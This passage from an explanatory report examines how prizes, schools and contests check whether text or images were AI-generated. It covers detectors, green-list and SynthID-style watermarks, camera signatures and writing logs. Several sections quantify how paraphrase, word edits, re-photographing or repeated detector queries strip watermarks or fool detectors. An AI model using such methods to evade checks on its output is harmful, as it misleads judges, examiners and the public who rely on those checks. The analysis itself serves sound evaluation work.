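Boréal concluded that Orélien had used AI while writing, but said it did not know how much and probably never would. Its finding was narrower than the Académie's "largely the product", even though Boréal had access to the drafts.

### Late checks and no agreed standard

Readers also checked the winning story in the Harper's Bazaar UK short story contest, whose judges included the novelist Ruth Ozeki. Soon after the magazine posted the story in June, they noted that Pangram flagged it as 100% AI-generated, according to *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26* (Harayda, 2026). It isn't clear how the author responded or whether the magazine investigated, so the flag remains only an accusation.

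In all four disputes, the doubts came after the organisers had publicly honoured the work. Three of the competitions had already announced winners. The Goncourt was still at the longlist stage, but Orélien's novel had won the Prix du Roman Fnac. Withdrawing an honour at that stage publicly damages the writer's name, while upholding it can look self-serving because the organisers are reviewing their own choice. Withdrawal can also hurt people nobody has accused. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled its whole list of eight winners in 2024 after the organisers concluded that three entries were AI-generated.

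An earlier check would be cheap for a prize. The Commonwealth Foundation could have asked five people for their drafts before announcing their names, without screening the other 7,801 entries. (A prize that allows AI, as Japan's Hoshi award does, has less need for one.)

The literary organisers also had no published standard of proof. The Commonwealth Foundation concluded that the writers had not used AI. The Caine Prize found no evidence that Kundizeza had, which left the burden of proof on the accusers. The Académie Goncourt acted on what it considered likely. If Pangram flagged a story whose drafts were incomplete but looked authentic, its author might keep the award under the Caine Prize's approach but lose a place on the longlist under the Académie Goncourt's. NeurIPS had a written rule from the start, but its chairs set the cut-offs only after seeing the first scores.

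From 2027, the Caine Prize will give judges guidance on raising concerns about AI and publish its process for reviewing them. Those documents would help most if they stated how certain the organisers must be before they withdraw an award, and whether a writer who has lost old drafts can keep an award.

Even a clear standard wouldn't settle which evidence was right. For the Commonwealth and Caine winners, the detector results conflicted with the inquiries' findings. The strength of a flag as evidence depends partly on how many entries are AI-written, which nobody knows for these prizes, and an inquiry can miss AI text that someone typed out by hand. There is no independent record of how these stories were written, so we can't use the disputes to calculate an error rate for either method. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score despite the prize's finding.

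## Can a watermark show that a machine wrote a text?

Detectors work from style, so a flag shows only that a story resembles AI writing. A watermark could give firmer evidence. The AI provider makes its system favour certain words, and can later calculate how unlikely that pattern would be in a text written without the system. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some of their text.

### How a green list works

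The simplest scheme is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Each time the model is about to choose a token (treated here as a word), a program takes three steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding word to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ, for example half.
3. The program raises the model's scores for all the green words by a fixed amount, and the model then draws its next word as usual.

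The lists change with each new word, so readers notice nothing. Suppose the boost multiplies a green word's odds by seven. If a green and a red word were equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance. If the red word had a 99% chance, the green one rises only from 1% to 7%, and the model will very likely still write the red word.

The tester needs the key but not the language model. For every word in a passage, the tester repeats the first two steps and checks whether the word is on the green list. In a passage of T words written without the key, about γT are green by chance. If g of them are green, the test score is:

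z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of green words typically differs from γT by chance. With 200 words and γ = 0.5, the tester expects 100 green words, give or take about 7. If the passage has 130, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high, provided the words' colours are independent of each other.

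### What editing does to the signal

Suppose someone changes 25% of the words at random. A word still contributes to the signal only if both it and the preceding word, which determined its list, are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The remaining words are green only half the time, as in unmarked text. The excess of 30 green words shrinks to about 17, and z falls to about 2.4.

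Some schemes set the list from the preceding four words instead. Five words in a row must then survive, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The excess shrinks to 7 and z to about 1.0. A tester who accepts a false positive rate of 1% needs a z of at least 2.33. At that threshold, the tester would still detect about half of such edited passages with the one-word scheme, but fewer than one in ten with the four-word scheme.

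Watermarks survive editing better in longer texts, because z grows with the square root of the length. A 3,600-word essay with the same share of green words would still have a z of about 4.3 after the same editing, even with the four-word scheme. People who edit by hand tend to rewrite some sentences and leave others alone, which preserves more unbroken runs than random changes do. Paraphrasing or translating the whole text leaves few runs intact. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) concludes from published tests that watermarks of this kind largely survive light edits, but paraphrase and translation make them much harder to detect.

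### SynthID-Text's tournament

A green list changes the probabilities the model draws from, which can slightly lower the quality of the writing. Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this by holding a tournament between words the model might have written anyway.

The model first draws several candidates for the next word, and the same word may come up more than once. After "The rain began to", for example, it might draw "fall", "ease", "fall" and "drum". The key and the preceding words determine a number between 0 and 1 for each distinct word, and the candidates are compared in pairs. "Ease" (0.8) beats "fall" (0.3), and "drum" (0.6) beats the other "fall". The two winners get new numbers, and the model writes "drum" because its new number is higher. The tester recalculates the numbers for every word in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text,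 because winning words tend to have high numbers.

The tournament does not have to change how often the model uses each word. The model draws both candidates in any match from its normal probabilities, and each is equally likely to win when we average over all possible keys. A single answer therefore has the same distribution as it would without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note, however, that repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike with one fixed key, and that SynthID-Text also has a setting that alters the probabilities to strengthen the signal.

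The method also shows why predictable text carries so little signal. Take a single match between two candidates. If they are the same word, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner's number averages 1/2. If they differ, the winner has the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. When the model gives each possible word a probability p, the average is therefore:

1/2 + (1/6) × (1 − Σp²)

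where Σp² is the chance that both candidates are the same word. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the average is 0.583. If one word has a probability of 99%, it is 0.503, an excess about 25 times smaller. Since z grows only with the square root of the length, the tester would need some 640 times as much text for an equally strong result.

Code, mathematics and short factual answers often allow few choices about what comes next. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it reduced correctness by at most three percentage points, but detection was close to chance, so a teacher would learn almost nothing from testing programming homework this way.

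### OpenAI's textGrain

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced textGrain, which takes a different approach and builds on Gumbel-max sampling. In Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the preceding words determine a random number for every possible next word, and the system picks the word with the best combination of random number and probability. Averaged over keys, each word is picked exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, but with one key the same context always leads to the same word, so answers become repetitive.

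According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's scheme combines this idea with the random split of a green list and sets an "entropy budget", which limits how much of the randomness in word choice the watermark can use. This keeps answers more varied but makes the signal harder to detect.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

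That drop is consistent with the arithmetic for a four-word scheme, and textGrain uses the four preceding tokens. But a detection rate for edited text is hard to interpret without the length of the passage, because a 3,000-word essay gives the tester far more evidence than a paragraph. OpenAI also said that good performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

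### Can the tester trust the false positive rate?

The main attraction of a watermark is that its false positive rate should be calculable mathematically, without tests on sample texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the calculated rate often doesn't hold in practice.

First, many schemes guarantee the false-positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a provider with an unlucky key has a rate of 10%. With a green list, a key is unlucky if it makes common word pairs green. Those pairs turn up in almost everyone's writing, so the colours of the words are not independent.

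Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each scheme, on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection when the target was 1%. On the worst collection, 14.7% of green-list keys were bad, compared with 4.5% for their own reconstruction of textGrain. Using four preceding tokens instead of one makes bad keys less common, because a given run of four rarely recurs outside repetitive text such as code. The longer context protects human writers but also makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

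A second problem is that the main version of SynthID-Text's detector uses a learned score with no known distribution for unmarked text, so someone has to set its threshold on a sample of such text. Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages for a false positive rate of 1%. The threshold worked on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, however, all 1,000 keys were bad, and with the average key the detector flagged more than a third of the unmarked programs. The threshold also became less accurate as the sample and the tested texts grew further apart in year.

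Google and Anthropic haven't published their deployed detectors, so their actual error rates may be lower. (Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this version but can't confirm it.) Still, as with trained detectors, a 1% error rate on web pages may not hold for student essays.

A stricter threshold can remedy the first problem. If the average false positive rate over all keys is 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. A tester who wants an overall risk of 1% can therefore set the threshold at 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. For a green list, that means a z of about 4.1, which the passage with 130 green words just reaches. At this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys, and their detectors still caught 99.3% of green-list texts and 99.9% of textGrain texts of 1,000 tokens. Detection fell more for shorter passages.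 The remedy doesn't work for SynthID-Text's learned score, because the calculation needs a false positive rate that holds for any kind of text.

### Who marks text, and who can test it

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking all text from Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026, wherever people use them. Anthropic has since added many earlier models, though it warns that the mark is less reliable on some of these. Its method is based on SynthID-Text. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, only for eligible users in the European Union. Customers who build products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

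| System | Text that carries the mark | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Claude | Models launched since August 2026 and many older ones, worldwide | Approved bodies, including educational organisations, regulators, media and researchers, and some companies |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Eligible EU users, with a gradual rollout from October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
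| OpenAI models in other companies' products | Only where the customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but a literary prize or an employer may not qualify. OpenAI decides on applications case by case and says it keeps its tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that companies tightly control both keys and detectors. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared.

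OpenAI had built an earlier text watermark but didn't release it. In August 2024, The Decoder (2024) reported the company's view that evading it was "trivial" and that it might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. OpenAI also had a commercial reason. Willison (2024) quoted an internal survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. A law that binds every provider weakens that reason, but only where the law applies, which may help explain why OpenAI began with the EU.

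### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, sets out how providers can comply. By November 18, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

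The duty to mark output began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. It has applied to systems already on the market since December 2, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The deadline did not give teachers or readers a tool for checking texts. On the same day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people test for text generated by the companies' own AI. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to invent text watermarking, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

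Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires AI providers, not students or novelists, to mark AI-generated text. A student who submits a watermarked essay therefore breaks no European marking rule, but may break the university's rules.

### How much would it help an exam board or a prize?

A watermark is most useful when it is found in a long prose text and the rules forbid all AI wording. Because it is in the wording, it also survives copy-typing, which process records are poor at detecting.

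Failing to find a watermark proves much less than finding one. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI wrote 10% of the entries to a contest and 40% of those came from systems that add a watermark. If the test detects 90% of watermarked entries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, an entry that isn't flagged still has about a 7% chance of being AI-written, down from 10%. Cheats can make the test less useful by choosing a system that doesn't watermark its output.

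Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap in watermarking. The watermark is usually added as the system picks each word, and people who run their own copy control that step. In one alternative, GaussMark, the provider adds a small random pattern to the model's weights, which users can't easily switch off. Dao and colleagues found that its detection rate fell from 99.4% to 89.4% under the strict threshold. The scheme also can't detect text from models released without it.

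Whether a text is watermarked also depends on where the writer lives. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Paris may be watermarked, while one it writes for a student in London probably isn't. If both students used Claude, both essays would be watermarked. If an international prize relied on watermarks, an entrant's chance of being caught would therefore depend partly on their country and choice of chatbot.

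An organiser would need to run a separate test for each provider, and the false positives can add up, as they do with several detectors. A shared system would be simpler. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work with OpenAI and others on interoperable SynthID tools, but OpenAI has its own scheme for text.

### Permitted help and false attribution

A watermark shows that a system produced the wording, but the system may only have been correcting someone else's text. Anthropic acknowledges that text Claude has proofread, translated or summarised can carry its watermark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the Act exempts proofreading from the marking duty. The Caine Prize's 2027 rules allow a story corrected by a grammar tool but not one translated by AI, and both could test positive for a watermark.

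A light correction should leave a weaker signal than a rewrite, because a system that is copying out someone's sentence has almost no choice about the next word. But a weak signal can add up over a long text. In a 5,000-word story, for example, AI might choose 1,000 words, 65% of them green, while half of the other 4,000 are green by chance. The story would then have 2,650 green words where the tester expects 2,500, giving a z of 4.2, the same score as the 200-word passage written entirely by AI. A high z means the text very probably contains some marked writing, but it doesn't show how much. Testing a long story in separate sections would help locate the marked parts, though each section gives weaker evidence.

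Watermarks also remain in copied text. A student may quote several paragraphs from a website without knowing that Claude wrote them, and the essay could then test positive even though the student wrote the rest. Examiners should therefore remove quotations before testing.

Deliberate forgery is harder but possible for some schemes. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outsider could infer a green-list pattern from a large number of marked outputs and produce human text that the tester flagged. Schemes that use four preceding tokens give a forger many more combinations to learn, which suggests, but does not prove, that they are harder to forge. A rival could more easily run someone's published story through an AI system and circulate the marked version as evidence. Prize organizers can guard against this by testing only the file the entrant submitted.

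People accused because of a watermark have few ways to challenge it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that only the provider with the secret key can run its test and that nobody can confirm the result independently. OpenAI's detector reports whether it found a watermark but doesn't name the user or reveal the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to disclose their settings, allow accredited audits and offer detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. Until that happens, an accused student can't repeat the test or find out whether the provider happened to choose a bad key.

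## Can a contest verify that a picture was not generated?

AI pictures have been winning contests since at least 2022, when an image made with the generator Midjourney won a category of the Colorado State Fair's art competition. A year later the artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards, then refused the prize because AI had generated his image. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) mentions both cases.

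In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo that appeared to have no head in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It won third place and the People's Vote, but the organisers disqualified it when he revealed that he had taken it in Aruba, according to My Modern Met's *Winner of AI Photo Contest Disqualified*. Astray wanted to prove "that human-made content has not lost its relevance", Smithsonian magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won* reports.

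### Fakes that outsiders noticed

Few entrants admit that their picture was generated. In 2026 several contests learned from members of the public that they had honoured an AI picture. One in Shanghai replaced its winner, which had fooled five professional judges, after the public pointed out flaws in the image (OECD's *AI-Generated Photo Wins Photography Contest, Deceives Judges in China*, 2026). In July a contest in Hohhot, in northern China, revoked first prize from a picture of three laughing sanitation workers after someone online noticed garbled characters on two of their vests, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). When a reporter asked about the picture, a staff member at the photographers' association that had run the contest looked at it and agreed that it was "too fake" (Yangcheng Evening News' *官方通报：摄影一等奖作品确系AI生成*, 2026).

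The camera maker Hasselblad chose 70 finalists from 108,000 entries to its 2026 Masters competition. In *The Week Photography Contests Lost the Plot*, alexkess writes that a garbled Coca-Cola label showed one finalist's picture to be AI-generated. Hasselblad reviewed the picture, confirmed a violation and replaced the finalist, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026).

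All three pictures contained visible mistakes. The cases show that judges can miss obvious fakes, but not how many better fakes have kept their prizes.

### Can viewers tell?

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, is the largest test of human viewers. It analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 people made in an online quiz in August 2024. Participants were right 62% of the time, and the totals imply that they mistook about four in ten real photographs for AI images. They did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes, which is a problem for nature contests.

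The three images that the most people misjudged were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which the light looks unnatural and a fast shutter seems to have frozen a helicopter's blades. Photographers often enter pictures in contests because the light is strange or the moment is unlikely, so the public may suspect some of the best honest entries.

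People's accuracy at spotting generated pictures varies with the images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on portraits chosen to be difficult. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,667 adults as a baseline for AI models. Those adults averaged 85% on a different set of portraits.

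The best of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8% on the same portraits. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also misclassified 22.7% of the real ones as AI. On average across all 19 models, about one answer in four changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples. An organiser who asks a chatbot about a suspicious entry may therefore get a different answer the next time.

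### How image detectors work

Some image detectors look for traces of the generator in the pixels. A program can break an image into patterns ranging from coarse, such as the change from sky to ground, to very fine, such as grain. When a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size, it can leave faint, regular fine patterns that a camera would not produce.

Many generators create an image in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels, which leaves another kind of trace. If a detector compresses the finished image and decodes it again with the same decoder, the image barely changes, because it has already been through that decoder. A photograph changes more. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested this on pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of real photographs. The method caught 94% to 100% of the AI pictures when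 it used the generator's exact decoder, but 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical version. Contest organizers rarely know which generator a cheat has used, and they can't run this test at all if the company keeps its decoder private.

Other detectors start with a general vision model, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content and texture. The developer then trains a small classifier on the numbers from many real and AI-generated images, much as text classifiers are trained on examples of writing.

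Image classifiers can also learn to rely on incidental differences between real and AI files, and may then score well on a careless test. Pandey found that every real photograph in Chameleon, a widely used test collection, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 AI images is. A program that measured only width would get an almost perfect score. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found a similar flaw in their own test. Their combination of three detectors classified 94.7% of 2,000 faces correctly, but the files' compression settings would have been enough to separate real from AI. On 80 screenshots, they could not show that the combination did better than chance.

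### New generators and altered files

Detectors lose much of their accuracy on generators that they were not trained on. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, ran 17 detectors on pictures from seven recent generators. Methods that had scored 91% to 96% on an older collection scored between 52% and 79%, where guessing would score 50%. ForgeLens caught 98.9% of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 but none from Google's Nano Banana 2, and flagged no real photographs in either test. DINO-Det, one of the stronger detectors overall, caught 29% of the Nano Banana 2 pictures and wrongly flagged about 5% of real ones. (The samples from these two commercial generators were fairly small.)

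Retraining a detector called LTD on pictures from one recent generator raised its accuracy on the new collection from 56% to 93%. But developers can only do this after a generator has come out, so entrants who use the newest one have an advantage at first.

Even a detector that knows the generator may fail if the file has changed. Compression and resizing discard fine detail, which is where many of the traces are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured this on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images. They tested the original files, copies that they had sent through social media and messaging services two to six times, and copies that they had scanned from paper or photographed from paper or a screen. The table shows four of their 17 specialised detectors and one general AI model:

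| Detector | AI images caught: original | AI images caught: shared online | AI images caught: re-photographed or scanned | Real images flagged: original | Real images flagged: re-photographed or scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% | 7.3% | 23.1% |

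SAFE's false positive rate falls after re-photographing only because SAFE then classifies almost every picture as real. AIDE's performance is steady, but it wrongly flags about one real picture in five. These results may overstate how well the specialised detectors work, since the researchers trained them on part of the same collection.

Newer detectors seem to lose less accuracy under compression. In its developers' own tests, the detector in *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) fell from 92.8% to 90.4% accuracy under heavy compression, while an older method fell from 85% to 70.5%. Re-photographed images remain harder to detect. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports that its detector caught 77% of original AI images but 45% of re-photographed or scanned ones.

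Unlike a newspaper that finds a picture on social media, a contest can insist on the original, full-size file. This avoids most accidental damage from sharing, but an entrant can still re-photograph or otherwise alter a picture before submitting it. The tests above used the same alterations for every detector, so someone who chose alterations to defeat a particular detector would probably succeed more often.

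False positives limit how widely a contest can use these tools. At its error rate on the test images, DRCT would have wrongly flagged almost 5,000 real photographs if Hasselblad had run it on all 108,000 entries. Among 70 finalists, it would have wrongly flagged about three. Commercial image detectors may be more accurate, but Singh and colleagues left them out of their study because outsiders can't examine how they were built.

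### What an image watermark can show

An AI provider can also watermark its pictures with a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but the provider's software can find. Google's watermark, SynthID, spreads the pattern across the whole picture so that part of it survives cropping, and Google designed it to withstand compression and screenshots. Singh and colleagues warn that such processing can still remove a watermark.

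In May 2026, OpenAI adopted SynthID for pictures made with ChatGPT, Codex or the OpenAI API, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. Kakao, a South Korean technology company, and ElevenLabs, known for AI voices, announced that they would use it too. By July, Massin had also named Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners.

Anyone with a Google account can test a picture for the SynthID watermark in the Gemini app or Google Search, so contest organisers don't need special approval. They do need it to test for Anthropic's and OpenAI's text watermarks. But entrants can also test their pictures for SynthID before submitting them.

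A watermark can show that an AI system was used on a picture without showing whether it generated the whole image. In April 2026 the lens maker Tokina withdrew the overall prize in its 2025 photo contest after Reddit users questioned the winner. The picture contained a SynthID watermark, which meant that a Google system had generated or edited it, according to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026). One Reddit user found a daytime video on the photographer's YouTube channel that seemed to show the same scene, so the photographer may have been there and replaced only the sky. Tokina cited a breach of its rules without saying which one.

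As with text, a missing watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

### What a camera's signature proves

Content Credentials take the opposite approach and can document a real photograph. They are signed metadata that follow C2PA, a standard developed by camera makers, media organisations and technology companies. They can record who made a file, when, where and with which tools, and editing software can add later edits to the record. The signing device or program computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and uses a secret key to sign both the fingerprint and the record. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the picture or the record has changed since.

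Some cameras have signed their pictures for years, and heise online reports that recent Google Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones are meant to do so too.

The signature doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the whole record. YouTube deletes the record by default when someone uploads a file, according to heise online. A watermark can help if it contains an identifier that links to a stored copy of the record. Some supporters of the standard hope that people will eventually treat any picture without credentials or a watermark as suspicious. That would be unfair in a 2026 contest, because many honest entrants own cameras that don't sign pictures, or have lost the record by saving a picture in older software.

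A valid camera signature shows that a particular kind of device recorded the file and that nobody has secretly changed it since, but it doesn't show what was in front of the lens. If someone photographs an AI picture on a screen, the camera will give the new photograph a valid signature. As the table shows, re-photographing also makes most detectors less reliable. The same act can therefore defeat both checks, so a judge who relies on them needs other evidence that the scene existed.

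### Raw files, neighbouring frames and sketches

Judges most often ask for the raw file, which holds the data from the camera's sensor before software turns it into a finished picture. They can compare it with the entry to see whether anything, such as an animal or a cloud, was added. Image generators normally produce only finished pictures, so a cheat would have to forge the raw file or photograph a generated picture on a screen. Checking raw files might have settled the Tokina and Nikon disputes sooner. In October 2026 Nikon stripped a researcher at Tsinghua University of first prize in its microscope video contest, after scientists noticed structures that "pop in and out of existence" and a PhD student reported what looked like an AI watermark. The winner said he had used AI only to make features easier to see. Some scientists said he could have removed the doubts by sharing the raw video,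 according to TechSpot.

A raw file is useful evidence, but requiring one from everybody would exclude some entrants. The National Wildlife Federation, an American conservation charity, doesn't ask for raw files in its photo contests because some phones and cheaper cameras can't produce them. Its rules require a single "camera-made" digital image and forbid both AI images and composites, which combine several photographs, according to PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026).

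A difficult case tested those rules in May 2026, when the federation gave its $1,000 grand prize to a picture of a sharp, motionless owl in front of a red and green aurora. Photographers objected that the aurora would have needed an exposure of at least ten seconds, during which the owl would have blurred, and that the bird's feet were wrong for its species. The federation contacted the photographer, examined the metadata and compared the entry with other photographs she supplied. It decided the picture was a composite and disqualified it. Many photographers still think AI made it.

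The federation didn't have to settle that question, because the picture broke its rules either way. A rule about the picture (one exposure, nothing added) has this advantage over a rule about the tool. Like the story prizes, the federation could also have asked only the likely winners for more evidence, and accepted something else from those without a raw file.

The frames taken just before and after the entry are a good alternative. Wildlife and sports photographers often take many pictures within seconds, and these should show the subject moving and the view shifting slightly. Repeated photographs of a still picture on a screen would not show these changes. Generated video has made this evidence weaker, and a photographer who took a single exposure cannot provide it.

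Illustrators have no raw file, so a contest can ask for sketches and layered files instead. A layered file keeps the rough drawing, outlines and colours of a digital picture separate, whereas a generated picture usually arrives as one flat image. Layers that show corrections and abandoned ideas are fairly persuasive evidence, but a person can trace a generated picture by hand and produce real layers. Sketches have the same weakness, especially if the artist makes them after the contest asks, so early versions with reliable dates are stronger evidence.

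Watching a finalist draw in a live session shows a judge whether that person has the skill to make such a picture. It doesn't prove that they made the one they entered, and it would be of little use for a photograph of a rare animal. For an illustration prize with five finalists, though, someone who can't draw would find it hard to pass a short session combined with a check of the layered files.

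A contest could also let entrants use AI and check how they used it. In 2023 World Press Photo announced that it would allow generative AI in its Open Format category, which mixed photographs with other elements, provided that photography remained the source and centre of the work. Entrants would have to declare whether they had used AI and how much, and the organisers would check every entry. After an outcry, World Press Photo excluded generative AI from the category that November, so the checks never took place. The declaration would have given the checker something specific to compare with the files, but someone would still have had to judge whether photography remained central to the work.

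### When does editing become generation?

Photographers routinely use software that contains AI. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) lists AI tools that remove the speckled noise from pictures taken in poor light, enlarge pictures by inventing detail (upscaling), remove objects and fill the gaps, or add things that were never there. A contest that bans "AI" without qualification bans all of these, though many photographers would consider noise removal ordinary cleanup.

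A blanket ban is even harder to apply to phone pictures, because phones process them automatically. alexkess argues that contests still lack a way to tell cheating from this processing. If the phone doesn't save a raw file, the entrant may have no unprocessed version to show, and may not know what the software has changed.

Detectors don't solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues also tested them on real photographs in which AI had removed or replaced an object or filled in an area. Average balanced accuracy, which gives real and altered pictures equal weight, ranged from 50% to 71%. Training on wholly generated pictures from a newer system, which had helped a lot before, made little difference here. Viewers in the Microsoft quiz also struggled, recognising fewer than half of the photographs in which AI had replaced one element.

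Fstoppers considers a rule against adding anything that wasn't in the original frame and would affect how people see the photograph. Replacing a blue sky with a stormy one would break the rule whether the photographer used AI or did it by hand. The rule doesn't cover colour changes, which add no object but can turn day into night or make one species look like another. It also leaves unclear whether upscaling is allowed, since invented texture in distant grass may not matter but invented feathers on a bird could mislead a biologist.

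The right limit therefore depends on what a contest leads its viewers to believe. A wildlife prize implies that the animal was there and looked like that, so its organizers can forbid edits that misrepresent either fact and compare finalists with their raw files. The Maryland State Fair's "Neon Lights" category implied neither, because it allowed "embellished" pictures. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the picture won that category in 2026 and that the backlash led to new rules on generative AI. In a category like that, a raw file would show how much an entrant had changed, but judges would need a written rule to decide whether it was too much.

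## Does a record of the writing process show who composed the text?

Writing software can record how a text took shape. Both story prizes relied on drafts and timestamps when they cleared their winners, and NeurIPS asked some suspected authors for version histories. Such records are good at revealing pasted text but much less reliable at revealing copy-typing, which means retyping an AI's text by hand.

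### What the software records

A version history, like the one in Google Docs, stores dated earlier versions of a document and the account that made each change. A keystroke log is far more detailed. It records when the writer pressed and released each key, so an analyst can measure every pause and find every deletion.

Grammarly Authorship, which writers can turn on in Google Docs or Microsoft Word, labels each part of a text as typed, pasted from a web page or chatbot, pasted from an unknown source, or changed with Grammarly's own tools. Its report also includes a replay of the writing. Grammarly (2024) distinguishes this from AI detection because the program tracks typing and the clipboard instead of judging the style of the finished text.

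The labels can still mislead. In Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025), a journalist describes a Grammarly report on one of his own articles. It classed 92% of the text as typed but labelled the source of the first sentence "unknown" because he had brought it over from another editor. More seriously, Grammarly labelled text that its own humanizer had rewritten "Typed by a Human", in green, and only a subheading disclosed that AI had rephrased it. Grammarly has since changed the label, according to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025).

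Turnitin launched a rival, Clarity, as a paid add-on in March 2025 (THE Journal, *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails*, 2025). Students have to write in its browser-based editor, according to HKU's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity*. Teachers can then replay the writing, see each paste and, if they have enabled the built-in AI assistant, read the student's conversation with it.

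Clarity also flags essays, and Turnitin's guide for instructors lists one flag for pasted words that make up more than 50% of the final text and another for pasted words that make up more than 40% of all words added during writing. Other flags mark essays with little revision or an unusually short writing time compared with classmates. A student who drafts 600 words of a 1,000-word essay in another program and pastes them in will be flagged for honest work. Writing time excludes idle time, so someone who thinks for an hour and types for 20 minutes is recorded as writing for 20 minutes. Turnitin says the flags show where a teacher may need to look more closely, and they can't support much more than that. According to UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity*, the university made Clarity available for two terms in 2026 but has not yet published its findings.

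### From pauses to composing

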